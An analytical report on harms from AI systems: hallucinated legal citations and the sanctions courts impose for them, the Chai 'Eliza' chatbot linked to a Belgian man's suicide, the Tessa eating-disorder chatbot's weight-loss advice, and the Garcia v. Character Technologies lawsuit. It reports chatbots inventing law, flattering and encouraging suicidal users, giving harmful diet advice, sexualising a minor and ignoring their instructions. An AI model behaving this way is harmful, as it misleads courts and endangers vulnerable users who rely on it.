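The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% that UNC Law Library cites come from the 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who tested vendors' claims that their legal tools were "hallucination-free" or avoided hallucinations. The researchers tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, along with OpenAI's GPT-4. Pfefferkorn calls the levels of hallucination they found disturbingly high.

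Even when a search finds a real case, the model can still misstate what the court decided. This mistake is harder to notice than "Varghese" was, because a reader who clicks on the citation will find a real decision.

Those rates are getting old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and if Charlotin is right that the tools have improved, the products now on sale should do better. The vendors have also changed what they promise. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes Charlotin's comparison of the companies' past and current marketing claims. He thought the main vendors had been somewhat more cautious than others, but that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

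Lawyers still get into trouble with newer products. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to using CoCounsel, Westlaw's research assistant. The court warned that the risk remains even when trusted legal companies sponsor the tool, according to Vaquill.

### A correction that kept the false law

Richard Rollo, a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, chaired the AI subcommittee of his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, and should have known the risk of invented citations. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), he was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and used it to draft and condense arguments. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed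 the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

On 27 January 2026 the defendants told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and legal propositions. The next day, Rollo admitted that he had used AI and filed a corrected version. According to the judge, Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the new version removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. It still relied on a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries that the decision does not contain.

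A day later Rollo complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court, and accused them of seeking a "litigation advantage". Will replied in her order of 1 July that lawyers have nothing to negotiate when one of them has submitted false citations. She required an explanation of who had typed the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, and why the propositions remained after the quotation marks were removed. She also asked the firm for its AI policies.

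On 13 November Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* reports that she found a lack of care. Delaware's rule makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, and Will held that these circumstances were exceptional. The firm had a policy from July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. Brinsa reports that Will did not send Rollo on an ethics course, because he had already taken several and led the firm's own training.

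An Oregon federal court had already dealt with a similar manoeuvre in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers deleted the invented cases but left the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The court held that this corrected nothing and called it a coverup. The financial penalty came to $110,204.38, the largest that Vaquill found for an American lawyer and about 44 times what Rollo paid. Part of the gap may arise because these figures combine fines with awards of the other side's legal fees. Even so, the two cases give lawyers little basis for predicting the financial penalty for a false correction.

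### What happens after a lawyer is caught

The outcome in *Mata* depended on what the lawyers did after Avianca challenged them, and later courts have repeatedly raised the same point. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In June, the Ninth Circuit sanctioned each of the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill, that court also said an early admission and apology might have reduced the penalty. *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 cases with sanctions and found that many judges had described prompt admission as the simplest way to reduce or avoid sanctions.

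Some lawyers conceal the errors or where they came from. A Colorado lawyer discovered the false citations before his hearing, did not tell the judge, and then blamed an intern. In November 2023 the state's disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. A federal government lawyer told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but did not say that an AI platform had produced the errors. Brinsa reports that the Justice Department's misconduct office found he had intentionally violated his duty of candour and referred him for possible discipline.

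In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, a lawyer submitted 23 fake citations, many of them after someone had alerted him to the problem. He argued that 90% of his citations were accurate. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, says the court was not impressed and imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake citations.

Other judges have gone beyond financial penalties and removed the lawyer from the case. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama disqualified a lawyer for unverified AI citations and called his conduct "recklessness in the extreme". Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports a similar decision in a Massachusetts insurance dispute. A California lawyer had used fictitious citations and holdings in three filings. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and made him pay up to $10,000 of the other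 side's costs.

In one of the more lenient responses, the majority of a Seventh Circuit panel reminded a lawyer to take care after receiving a brief full of errors. Judge Hamilton dissented. He found "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other cases, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, their local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. In *Mata*, by contrast, signing a colleague's brief without checking it had counted heavily against LoDuca.

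### When the court itself relies on an invented case

The false citations in the cases above were caught before they decided anything, but those in a Georgia case were not. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, reported what appeared to be the first known ruling in favor of a party who had seemingly relied on invented AI citations. A three-judge panel of the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order in June 2025.

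This case matters more than its single entry in the count suggests. The opponent and the judge are both supposed to catch false citations, but here neither did before the appeal. Many losing parties never appeal, because they lack money or don't know that anything was wrong, and similar failures in their cases would not appear in Charlotin's list.

Judges have also made errors. In 2025 Chuck Grassley, who chairs the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, publicly criticised two judges for issuing faulty rulings. Bloomberg Government describes those rulings as part of the same problem. Langham counts four American entries attributed to judges in 2025 and four more in 2026 up to late July. These numbers are small, but a ruling has more force than a brief, and a lawyer who finds an invented case in a ruling has to tell the judge.

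### Who pays for it

Clients often lose more than their lawyers, though the lawyers attract most of the attention. Clients pay for a brief that may damage their case, and if a judge disqualifies their lawyer, they have to find another one in the middle of a lawsuit. Pfefferkorn notes that the affected cases include criminal prosecutions and disputes over whether parents keep their legal rights to a child. Harm to clients can be hard to prove, however. Mata lost because he filed his claim too late, and real citations might not have changed that. Rollo's clients won their fee dispute.

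People without a lawyer face the penalties for invented citations themselves. In one of the earliest entries on Charlotin's list, a self-represented plaintiff in Maine submitted two invented cases in a suit against a mortgage company. In June 2023 the court dismissed the complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay legal fees and costs. Charlotin's entry does not show whether the court would have dismissed the complaint without the false cases.

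Opposing lawyers spend time looking for decisions that don't exist, and courts increasingly compensate them for it. In Illinois, a judge ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), however, a California appeals court imposed a sanction of about $10,000 for a brief with hallucinated citations but refused the opponent's request for fees because the opponent should have caught the errors, according to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*. This reasoning gives opposing lawyers a strong motive to check citations, but it leaves the innocent side to pay its own fees for dealing with the fake ones.

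Judges lose time as well. In Texas, Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo dealt with a brief in which the only real case was one the opposing lawyer had supplied. She wrote that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had few resources to find false citations or keep up with the growing case law on punishing them. In New York, Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst found five non-existent cases in a plaintiff's motion and had to research lawyer misconduct instead of settling what he called a routine procedural matter, Bloomberg Government reported.

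Chatbots also attribute invented opinions to real judges. Castel thought this serious enough in *Mata* to require letters to each judge named. It happened again in England, in a dispute worth about £16 million between two Nigerian oil companies. According to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarises, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The damage to a judge's reputation is hard to measure. The more practical risk is that readers are less inclined to check a ruling that carries a well-known judge's name.

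### Fines, rules, training and checkers

Courts have used fines to deter invented citations for three years, but most of the fines are small. Among the US lawyer entries with a dollar figure, the median is $3,000, by Vaquill's count, and only 69 are $5,000 or more. Langham's figures suggest that the typical case now brings a lighter response, although she describes the record as a crackdown. Courts imposed a monetary sanction in 97 of 524 US cases in 2025, or 19%, and in 58 of 668 in 2026 up to late July, or 9%. Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still open, as *Leiske* was at the time, so the final gap between the two years should be narrower.

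Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. Such a fine might deter lawyers who know the risk and take it anyway. It would do less to deter those who believe the citations are real, and she found that many of the lawyers in her sample had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Some lawyers appear more than once, which suggests that penalties are a weak deterrent, though a lawyer's second filing may predate the first penalty.

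The courts' practice of reducing penalties for lawyers who confess quickly also has a limit. It encourages lawyers to own up, which saves everyone time, but it doesn't encourage them to check their citations before they file. If anything, a lawyer who knows that an apology will keep the fine to a few thousand dollars has slightly less reason to spend an afternoon checking cases on Westlaw.

Under certification rules, lawyers declare that they have verified their citations. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but declined to adopt one. According to Vaquill, the Ninth Circuit imposed a narrower requirement, ordering the firm it had sanctioned in *Lnu* to provide certification for two years.

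There is a good argument that such rules add little. A signature on a court filing already certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry, as Will wrote in *Leiske*. In *Mata*, LoDuca even swore that his brief was true without having read the cases. A new form can still remind an honest lawyer to check citations, and it makes a later excuse less believable. Pfefferkorn speculates that lawyers may not take the warning seriously until every court makes them declare that they understand AI's fallibility and every state bar requires training on it. Even then, she expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and file false citations.

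*Leiske* is the hardest case for anyone who relies on policy and training. The firm had a sensible rule and had taught it to its staff, and the lawyer who broke it had taught others. The failure came at the step where an experienced person opens the cited decision and reads it. Will's ruling may also affect what firms learn from the case, since the policy protected the firm from a penalty but did not prevent the bad brief. Knowing about hallucinations was not enough to prevent the error, but this does not show that training is useless, because nobody records the briefs that trained lawyers fix before filing.

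Software can do part of the checking. Charlotin has built a reference checker, PelAIkan, that flags hallucinations, and he offers demonstrations of it on the same page as his list, so he has an interest in the remedy. A program connected to a legal database can easily check whether a citation exists. Such a program would have caught the invented cases in the *Mata* brief before LoDuca signed it in 2023. It would have passed *Perconti*, which is a real decision. Catching that error means comparing what the brief attributes to the case with what the court wrote, and a language model doing the comparison can itself make mistakes.

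A 2026 proposal by Shay Elbaum, listed in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026), would require lawyers and self-represented people to attach copies of any unpublished case they cite. The requirement would cover self-represented people, whom bar discipline and law-firm training cannot reach, and would give the judge the text of the case. The copies would have to come from a court or a legal database, because when Castel demanded copies in *Mata*, he received several pages of text generated by ChatGPT.

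Oliver Roberts proposes requiring courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office, which would produce better data than one researcher's list. Even a complete register of sanctions would leave out the false citations that nobody noticed. Estimating how many there are would require looking up every case cited in a random sample of ordinary filings.

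## Two cases from 2023: the Eliza companion and the Tessa eating-disorder chatbot

Two chatbots that made news in 2023 wrote to people who could not check the replies the way a lawyer can look up a citation in a database. Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai, exchanged messages with a Belgian man for six weeks before he died by suicide. Tessa, a chatbot from an American charity for people with eating disorders, gave its users weight-loss advice.

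### Six weeks of messages

La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) is based on a two-hour interview with the man's widow. The Belgian newspaper calls the couple Claire and Pierre to protect their two young children. Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties. Over about two years he had become obsessed with climate change, withdrawn from his family and turned to religion. Well before he found the chatbot, Claire had pushed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him.

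Claire found the conversations on Pierre's computer and phone after his death, and the newspaper's journalists read them. They began with overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. The chatbot was sycophantic, agreeing with Pierre almost every time and never contradicting him. Later it wrote that his wife and children were dead, that he loved Eliza more than Claire, and that he and Eliza would live together "as one person, in paradise". Pierre proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity. In the last exchange, the chatbot asked why he had not acted sooner if he wanted to die, and whether he still wanted to join it. It did not urge him to stop or to get help.

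Claire is convinced that her husband would still be alive if he had not talked to Eliza, and a psychiatrist who saw him occasionally agreed. Their view is some evidence because they knew him. But he was already unwell, and one death is not enough to establish whether chatbots cause self-harm.

### A model tuned to keep people talking

La Libre's article described Eliza as using ChatGPT technology. The model was in fact based on GPT-J, a freely available model with six billion parameters from a group called EleutherAI. Chai Research, the company behind the app, had trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue made its replies bland. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a paper from the company, describe how Chai then selected replies:

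1. The model writes several candidate replies to the user's message.
2. A second, smaller model scores each candidate for how engaging it is likely to be.
3. The app shows the user the candidate with the highest score.

The scoring model learned from past chats. Its simplest version counted a reply as engaging if the user answered it. In live tests, using the model to select replies made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. The simplest version would have counted a reply as unengaging if it persuaded a desperate user to close the app and call a doctor.

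Nobody outside Chai knows whether this exact system chose the replies Pierre received. But Chai co-founder Thomas Rialan told the technology site Motherboard that "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work and that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI. His admission concerns the product's design, not any particular message.

Chai measured safety much more crudely. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (April 2023), Lu, Korshuk and colleagues used an automatic classifier to estimate how likely each reply was to be safe. GPT-J trained on novels averaged 50.5%, and the safest of their five versions reached 70.2%. Their categories for filtering training data covered hate, sexual content and violence, but not self-harm. Two months later, in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues included self-harm, but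 they measured safety by the share of words in users' conversations that appeared on a list of unsafe words. This measure would not count the promise of a shared life in paradise as unsafe, because it contains no such word. The share fell, and they concluded that the model was safe for real-world use. Their paper does not mention the Belgian death.

### The warning Chai added

William Beauchamp, Chai's other co-founder, told Motherboard that after hearing of the death, his team had "worked around the clock" on a feature that would show a help message underneath when a user raised an unsafe subject, as Twitter and Instagram do. He sent a sample in which a character answered a question about suicide by suggesting a hotline. Motherboard then tested the app, which still produced detailed harmful information about suicide when testers explicitly asked for help to die.

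Beauchamp compared Chai with social networks, but a help message on Twitter accompanies something another person wrote. Chai's own model writes its replies, so the company could block a harmful one. This difference points to a weakness in the design, since adding a hotline still lets the user read the harmful text.

Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, Mathieu Michel, called the death "a grave precedent", according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*. He wanted to establish who was responsible and announced that he would act against the misuse of AI.

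### What the excerpts leave open

Readers of the newspaper saw only a few lines from six weeks of conversation, so they cannot tell how Pierre's messages shaped the replies or whether the chatbot ever discouraged him from suicide. Belga News Agency says the chatbot did not try to, but outsiders cannot check the full log. English translations also differ, with "heaven" in Belga's version and "paradise" in others.

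The excerpts also don't show which Eliza Pierre was talking to. The app's default character was named Eliza, but Motherboard found several user-created characters with the same name. A character's creator could write its first message, facts for it to remember, and a prompt, much like a system prompt, to shape its conversations. Chai also let users regenerate or edit a reply. There is no sign that Pierre did so, but the printed excerpts would not show it if he had.

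*Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023) quotes Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI lecturer who helped arrange the interview with Claire, as saying that a person was obviously having fun with Pierre through the chatbot. She pointed to exclamation marks and human-sounding phrases in the chats, such as "Work sucks". This is weak evidence, since a model trained on novels will produce such phrases by itself. De Ketelaere had also found that the platform's rules did not let developers type replies in real time.

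Chai could probably answer some of these questions. Lu and colleagues wrote in their June paper that the platform logs every conversation and that staff can trace an exchange if a user flags a reply. Pierre was unlikely to have flagged one, though, because he treated the character as his confidant.

De Ketelaere also told Lovens that the chatbot should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as the word "suicide" came up. Tessa's designers had already worked with such a trigger.

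### Tessa's script and its trial

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest American non-profit for people affected by eating disorders, funded the chatbot Tessa. University researchers built it on the platform of X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. Tessa delivered a prevention programme called Body Positive in eight conversations on subjects such as media images and critical comments. The researchers wrote its replies in advance, and an algorithm classified each user message as positive or negative and picked a reply to match.

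*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team tested Tessa. Over six months, seven reviewers read the transcripts of 2,409 users, which contained 52,129 user comments. They found many problems with the script. For example, when one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa replied that she should "keep on recognizing" her great qualities. The team replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording and added replies for negative answers.

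Tessa's crisis trigger also misfired. A user wrote that she was "only hurting myself" with negative talk about her body, and Tessa asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, the chatbot got stuck in a loop, and she left for good. The team kept the trigger on in case it caught a real crisis. That seems the right choice, because losing a user to a false alarm is a smaller harm than continuing as usual when a user mentions suicide.

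The team then ran a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), which compared Tessa with a waiting list in 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. After six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen more among the women who used Tessa, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. Their odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high as those of the women on the waiting list. Tessa made no difference to depression or anxiety.

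This Tessa's algorithm selected replies from a script, so the chatbot could not compose new answers, though it could choose a bad one. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that it was less tightly scripted than its makers said and not truly rule-based, citing the algorithm and the reply about "great qualities". That reply came from the script, though Chan and colleagues themselves called the chatbot a hybrid.

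### The helpline closes

NEDA put Tessa online in February 2022. It also ran a helpline that was more than 20 years old and staffed by a few employees and many volunteers. The helpline was badly overstretched. KFF Health News reports that it could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts and that some people waited six to eleven days for an answer. A NEDA vice president said the volunteers had no crisis training and that such waits were unacceptable.

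The helpline's four employees voted to unionise, and the result became official on 27 March 2023. Four days later, NEDA told them all that it was cutting their jobs. They filed unfair labour practice charges, alleging that NEDA had retaliated against the union, according to Global News' *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice*. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said NEDA had business reasons for closing the helpline and had been considering it for three years.

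Thompson later said that people had confused two separate decisions, one about the helpline and one about Tessa. That is hard to accept because she had written to the volunteers on 31 March that NEDA would "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, and had named Tessa as the resource for individuals and families (Michigan Public, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023).

Even the original Tessa had not been tested for that job. Its trial was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one. Chan and colleagues excluded women who screened positive and gave them information about how to get help, including NEDA's helpline.

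### The weight-loss advice

In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it listed ideas including "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it gave her a target rate of weight loss and a daily calorie limit. The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023) adds that Tessa suggested where to buy a device for measuring body fat, after Maxwell told it she had used one while ill.

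These accounts rest on screenshots, but not only on Maxwell's. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body, and it recommended cutting calories. Before the shutdown, Gizmodo also found that Tessa did not respond to simple prompts such as "I hate my body".

NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots. Thorbecke reports in *National Eating Disorders Association takes its AI chatbot offline* that Thompson at first blamed "bad actors" trying to trick the chatbot, and said only a small fraction of users had received the bad advice. Some people may well have tried to trick it, since Thompson counted 28,000 messages over that holiday weekend. But Maxwell and Conason got the bad advice without prompt manipulation, by asking about food and weight as many people with an eating disorder would.

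Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told The New York Times that the feature had departed from its guidelines 0.1% of the time. At that rate, the weekend's messages would have included about 28 bad answers. But an average over all messages is a poor measure of the risk to someone who asks about losing weight, and two people who did so both got harmful advice.

### Who changed Tessa?

Rauws told Michigan Public that Cass had upgraded its systems in 2022 and added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. Tessa could now write answers that nobody had scripted. The people involved gave conflicting accounts of this change and of earlier complaints:

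| Event | NEDA | Cass | The researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative feature, 2022 | Cass never told it, and it would not have agreed | The contract covered the change | They had tested only prewritten replies |
| Advice to avoid "unhealthy" snacks, October 2022 | It passed on a complaint | The text was scripted, not generated | They did not write it |
| A generated answer outside the guidelines, early 2023 | Thompson did not know which event Rauws meant | NEDA reported it and Cass dealt with it | No public account |

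The first disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a contract can permit upgrades without anyone telling the client that a particular upgrade will let the chatbot write its own answers. The last disagreement matters more because, if Rauws is right, NEDA had seen Tessa produce an unsuitable generated answer months before Maxwell did, and still told helpline volunteers that it was moving towards Tessa. Rauws declined to give details, citing the user's privacy, so outsiders cannot check his account. Both organisations apologised.

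Cass said the snack advice was scripted, and the researchers said the script was not theirs, so neither side accepts having written it. A shared record of changes would have shown who did, and Chan and colleagues had recommended keeping one.

### Changing a system after the test

Chai released its product with few safeguards against conversations like Pierre's. The company's testing mostly measured whether users kept using it. Tessa had gone through months of transcript review and a randomised trial. Its replies were prewritten at the time, which made it safe to test this way because reviewers could read everything it was able to write. Cass then introduced answers composed by a model. No complete list of those answers exists, and the trial's results do not apply to them.

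In January 2022, a month before NEDA launched Tessa, Chan and colleagues warned that transcripts needed regular review even after a program was "finalized", because a change could unexpectedly introduce new problems. Some of their own fixes had caused such problems. For example, the command for stopping messages broke after they set up a reminder in January 2020 for users who had not entered an ID.

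No public account describes a review of the generative feature before it went live that was similar to the original one. A new review need not have taken much work, since the original took at most 60 hours of reading over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings. A reviewer could have found the problem with simple questions. Maxwell got the diet advice by asking Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders and then asking for more detail.

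## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a teenager and a companion chatbot

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after ten months of conversations with characters on the companion app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October. She later told a US Senate subcommittee that hers was the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*).

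Garcia's suit never reached a trial, but it produced chat logs, sworn statements and a 49-page ruling. That is a much fuller record than the few lines in a newspaper that are public from the Belgian man's chats with Eliza.

### What Garcia alleges

According to *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024), Sewell started using the app two weeks after he turned 14. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys. Within two months he had become withdrawn and quit the school basketball team. He was late for school six times because he could not wake up, and he spent his snack money on a $9.99 monthly subscription. A therapist who saw him five times in late 2023 diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist knew nothing about the app and advised him to spend less time on social media.

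Garcia alleges that several characters engaged in sexual role-play with Sewell, although he had mentioned his age in his chats. She also alleges that the Daenerys chatbot kept bringing up suicide after he wrote about it. It asked whether he had a plan and, when he expressed doubt about it, replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it."

His parents took his phone away on 23 February, after he got into trouble at school. He found it five days later and wrote to Daenerys that he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he came right now, and it answered, "please do my sweet king". He died shortly afterwards.

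The wording of this last exchange is well documented, but its meaning is less clear. In an earlier chat Sewell had promised to "keep living and trying to get back to you", so returning to Daenerys did not always mean death in their story. A model continuing a romance will readily generate a request for an absent lover to come home, and a filter for dangerous words would not flag that reply. A person who had also read his earlier messages about suicide would probably have been alarmed. In a chat quoted by The New York Times, however, Daenerys discouraged self-harm, telling Sewell not to talk like that and saying it would not let him hurt himself.

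Garcia acknowledges in her complaint that some of the logs have a further weakness. Users could edit a character's reply, and the app then marked it as "edited". That mark appears in some of Sewell's chats, and Garcia could not tell whether the original replies, which the company should have had, were more or less harmful.

Garcia's lawyers said their most significant evidence of causation was a message that Sewell sent to the character minutes before he died, but it is blacked out in the published version of their brief. Garcia told the senators that she had not been allowed to see her son's final words because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

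### The design choices she blames

Much of the complaint concerns how the company built the app. The characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm", and three dots appeared before their replies, as they do when a person is typing. Many characters insisted they were real people when users asked, and some presented themselves as therapists. Until about July 2024, the app stores listed Character.AI as suitable for children aged 12 and over, and Garcia alleges that nothing stopped a minor from signing up.

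Her side also tested whether characters followed their creators' instructions, which work much like a system prompt. The testers set up a character who "would never kiss or be sexual with anyone", and after a few exchanges it kissed the user. Another character, told never to tell stories, told one on request. The tests lasted about two hours and the plaintiff's side ran them, so they are weak evidence of how often characters broke their instructions. The results are consistent with how language models work, since an instruction is only one part of the text that shapes a reply.

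Some of these choices are more closely connected to Sewell's death than others. An effective age check would have kept him off the app, and a crisis protocol might have interrupted the conversations about suicide. It is much harder to show that he would have lived if the characters had not used filler words like "Uhm".

Garcia has better evidence that the founders could have foreseen an attachment like her son's. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked on LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot. The LaMDA paper, which lists both as authors, warned that people extend social expectations to humanlike systems even when they know the systems are not human. Shazeer later said in an interview that he wanted to get the product to customers quickly and "let people figure out what it's good for". This is his own account of the company's approach to the release, but not an admission that the app was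 unsafe.

### Google's part

According to the complaint, Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two engineers left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024, Google rehired the founders and licensed their model in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a defective component, because the model allegedly originated at Google, and for knowingly helping Character Technologies distribute a dangerous product. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, replied that Google had no role in Sewell's death, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

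In August 2025, Shazeer denied the facts behind the component theory. He swore that the model was new and contained no Google trade secrets, proprietary code or proprietary data, although it drew on research he had published while at Google. He also said that Microsoft and Oracle had supplied most of the company's computing power until March 2023. As a defendant, he had an obvious interest in denying the theory, and no jury weighed his account against Garcia's.

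### The argument from free speech

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing mainly that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, barred it. The company relied on users' right to receive speech, whoever or whatever produces it, so it did not need to show that a chatbot has rights.

American courts had rejected similar claims. Families had blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, as Courthouse News reported. "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims," the company's lawyer wrote. The remedies Garcia wanted would also have affected what other people could read. Her proposals included stopping characters from telling personal anecdotes and using the word "I". Millions of adults use the app for interactive fiction, which would be hard to write under those rules.

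If chatbot output were not speech at all, the effects would also reach well beyond this app. A state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and the First Amendment would not protect their users.

Garcia replied that speech requires someone who means to express something. She cited a 1983 appeals decision that Blackie the Talking Cat was not a person and so had no right to free speech (Bomboy, 2025, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). Character Technologies answered that the passage was a humorous footnote and did not address listeners' rights. That seems right, so Garcia's argument depends on intention. Three youth and AI advocacy groups supported her on that point, arguing in a brief that a language model picks statistically likely words and does not intend to communicate anything (quoted in O'Shea, *Artificial Intelligence, Free Speech,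 and Corporate Constitutional Rights*).

However, the intention argument is incomplete, because people chose the training data, tuned the model and wrote the characters' descriptions, and some of those choices were expressive. It is hard to determine how much of that expression remains in a particular reply.

### What the judge decided in May 2025

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the suit go ahead in her *Order* (2025). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The order's account of Sewell's last months therefore comes from Garcia's amended complaint and is not a finding of fact.

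On speech, Conway first agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of male customers under 21. The company then had to show that the output was speech, and she found that it had mostly offered analogies, such as likening its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. The Supreme Court had protected games partly because they communicate ideas through plot and dialogue. Conway wanted the company to explain how its chatbot's output was similar, and wrote that it had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

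She also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company relies on a language model to decide what is hateful in its moderation. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the situation Barrett described "at this stage", and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech. She left open whether it was speech, and the company could have raised the defence again with more evidence.

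Conway also considered whether the app was a product for the purposes of product liability. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but in Florida the rule covers only products, and Character Technologies called its app a service. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and they disagree about apps. Conway relied on a Florida case in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft hit someone, and the victim claimed that the app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than an idea it conveyed.

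Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the missing age checks and the human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful exchanges "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

This distinction works well for age checks, which have nothing to do with what a character says, but less well for a character's personality, because designing a chatbot largely means making some sentences more likely than others. At trial the company would surely have argued that the words did the harm, and that her distinction protected it from claims about the words.

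Conway also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care. Florida law does not usually hold people responsible for preventing the suicide of someone who is not in their custody. But she held that, on the alleged facts, releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She also allowed both theories against Google to proceed, but noted that the component theory would fail if Garcia meant only that the startup had used similar technology that Google had made public.

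She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the two founders renew their objection that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

### Objections to the ruling

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from a conservative think tank, argued that the ruling was mistaken. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech organisation, calls Conway's constitutional analysis cursory. The company asked for an immediate appeal, and FIRE filed a brief in support.

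The critics have a point that the judge wrote little on such a large question. But the argument before her was thin and she had no evidence yet about how the model worked, which is a decent reason to wait. O'Shea goes too far when she writes that a finding of speech would have ended the case. The First Amendment allows some liability for speech, and a claim about age checks might have survived anyway.

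The order is a trial court's ruling, so it does not bind other judges, though lawyers can cite it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary, law professor Goldman predicted that the order would encourage more suits. He thought early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that the suits might overrun the AI industry.

### More families, and a ban on teenage chat

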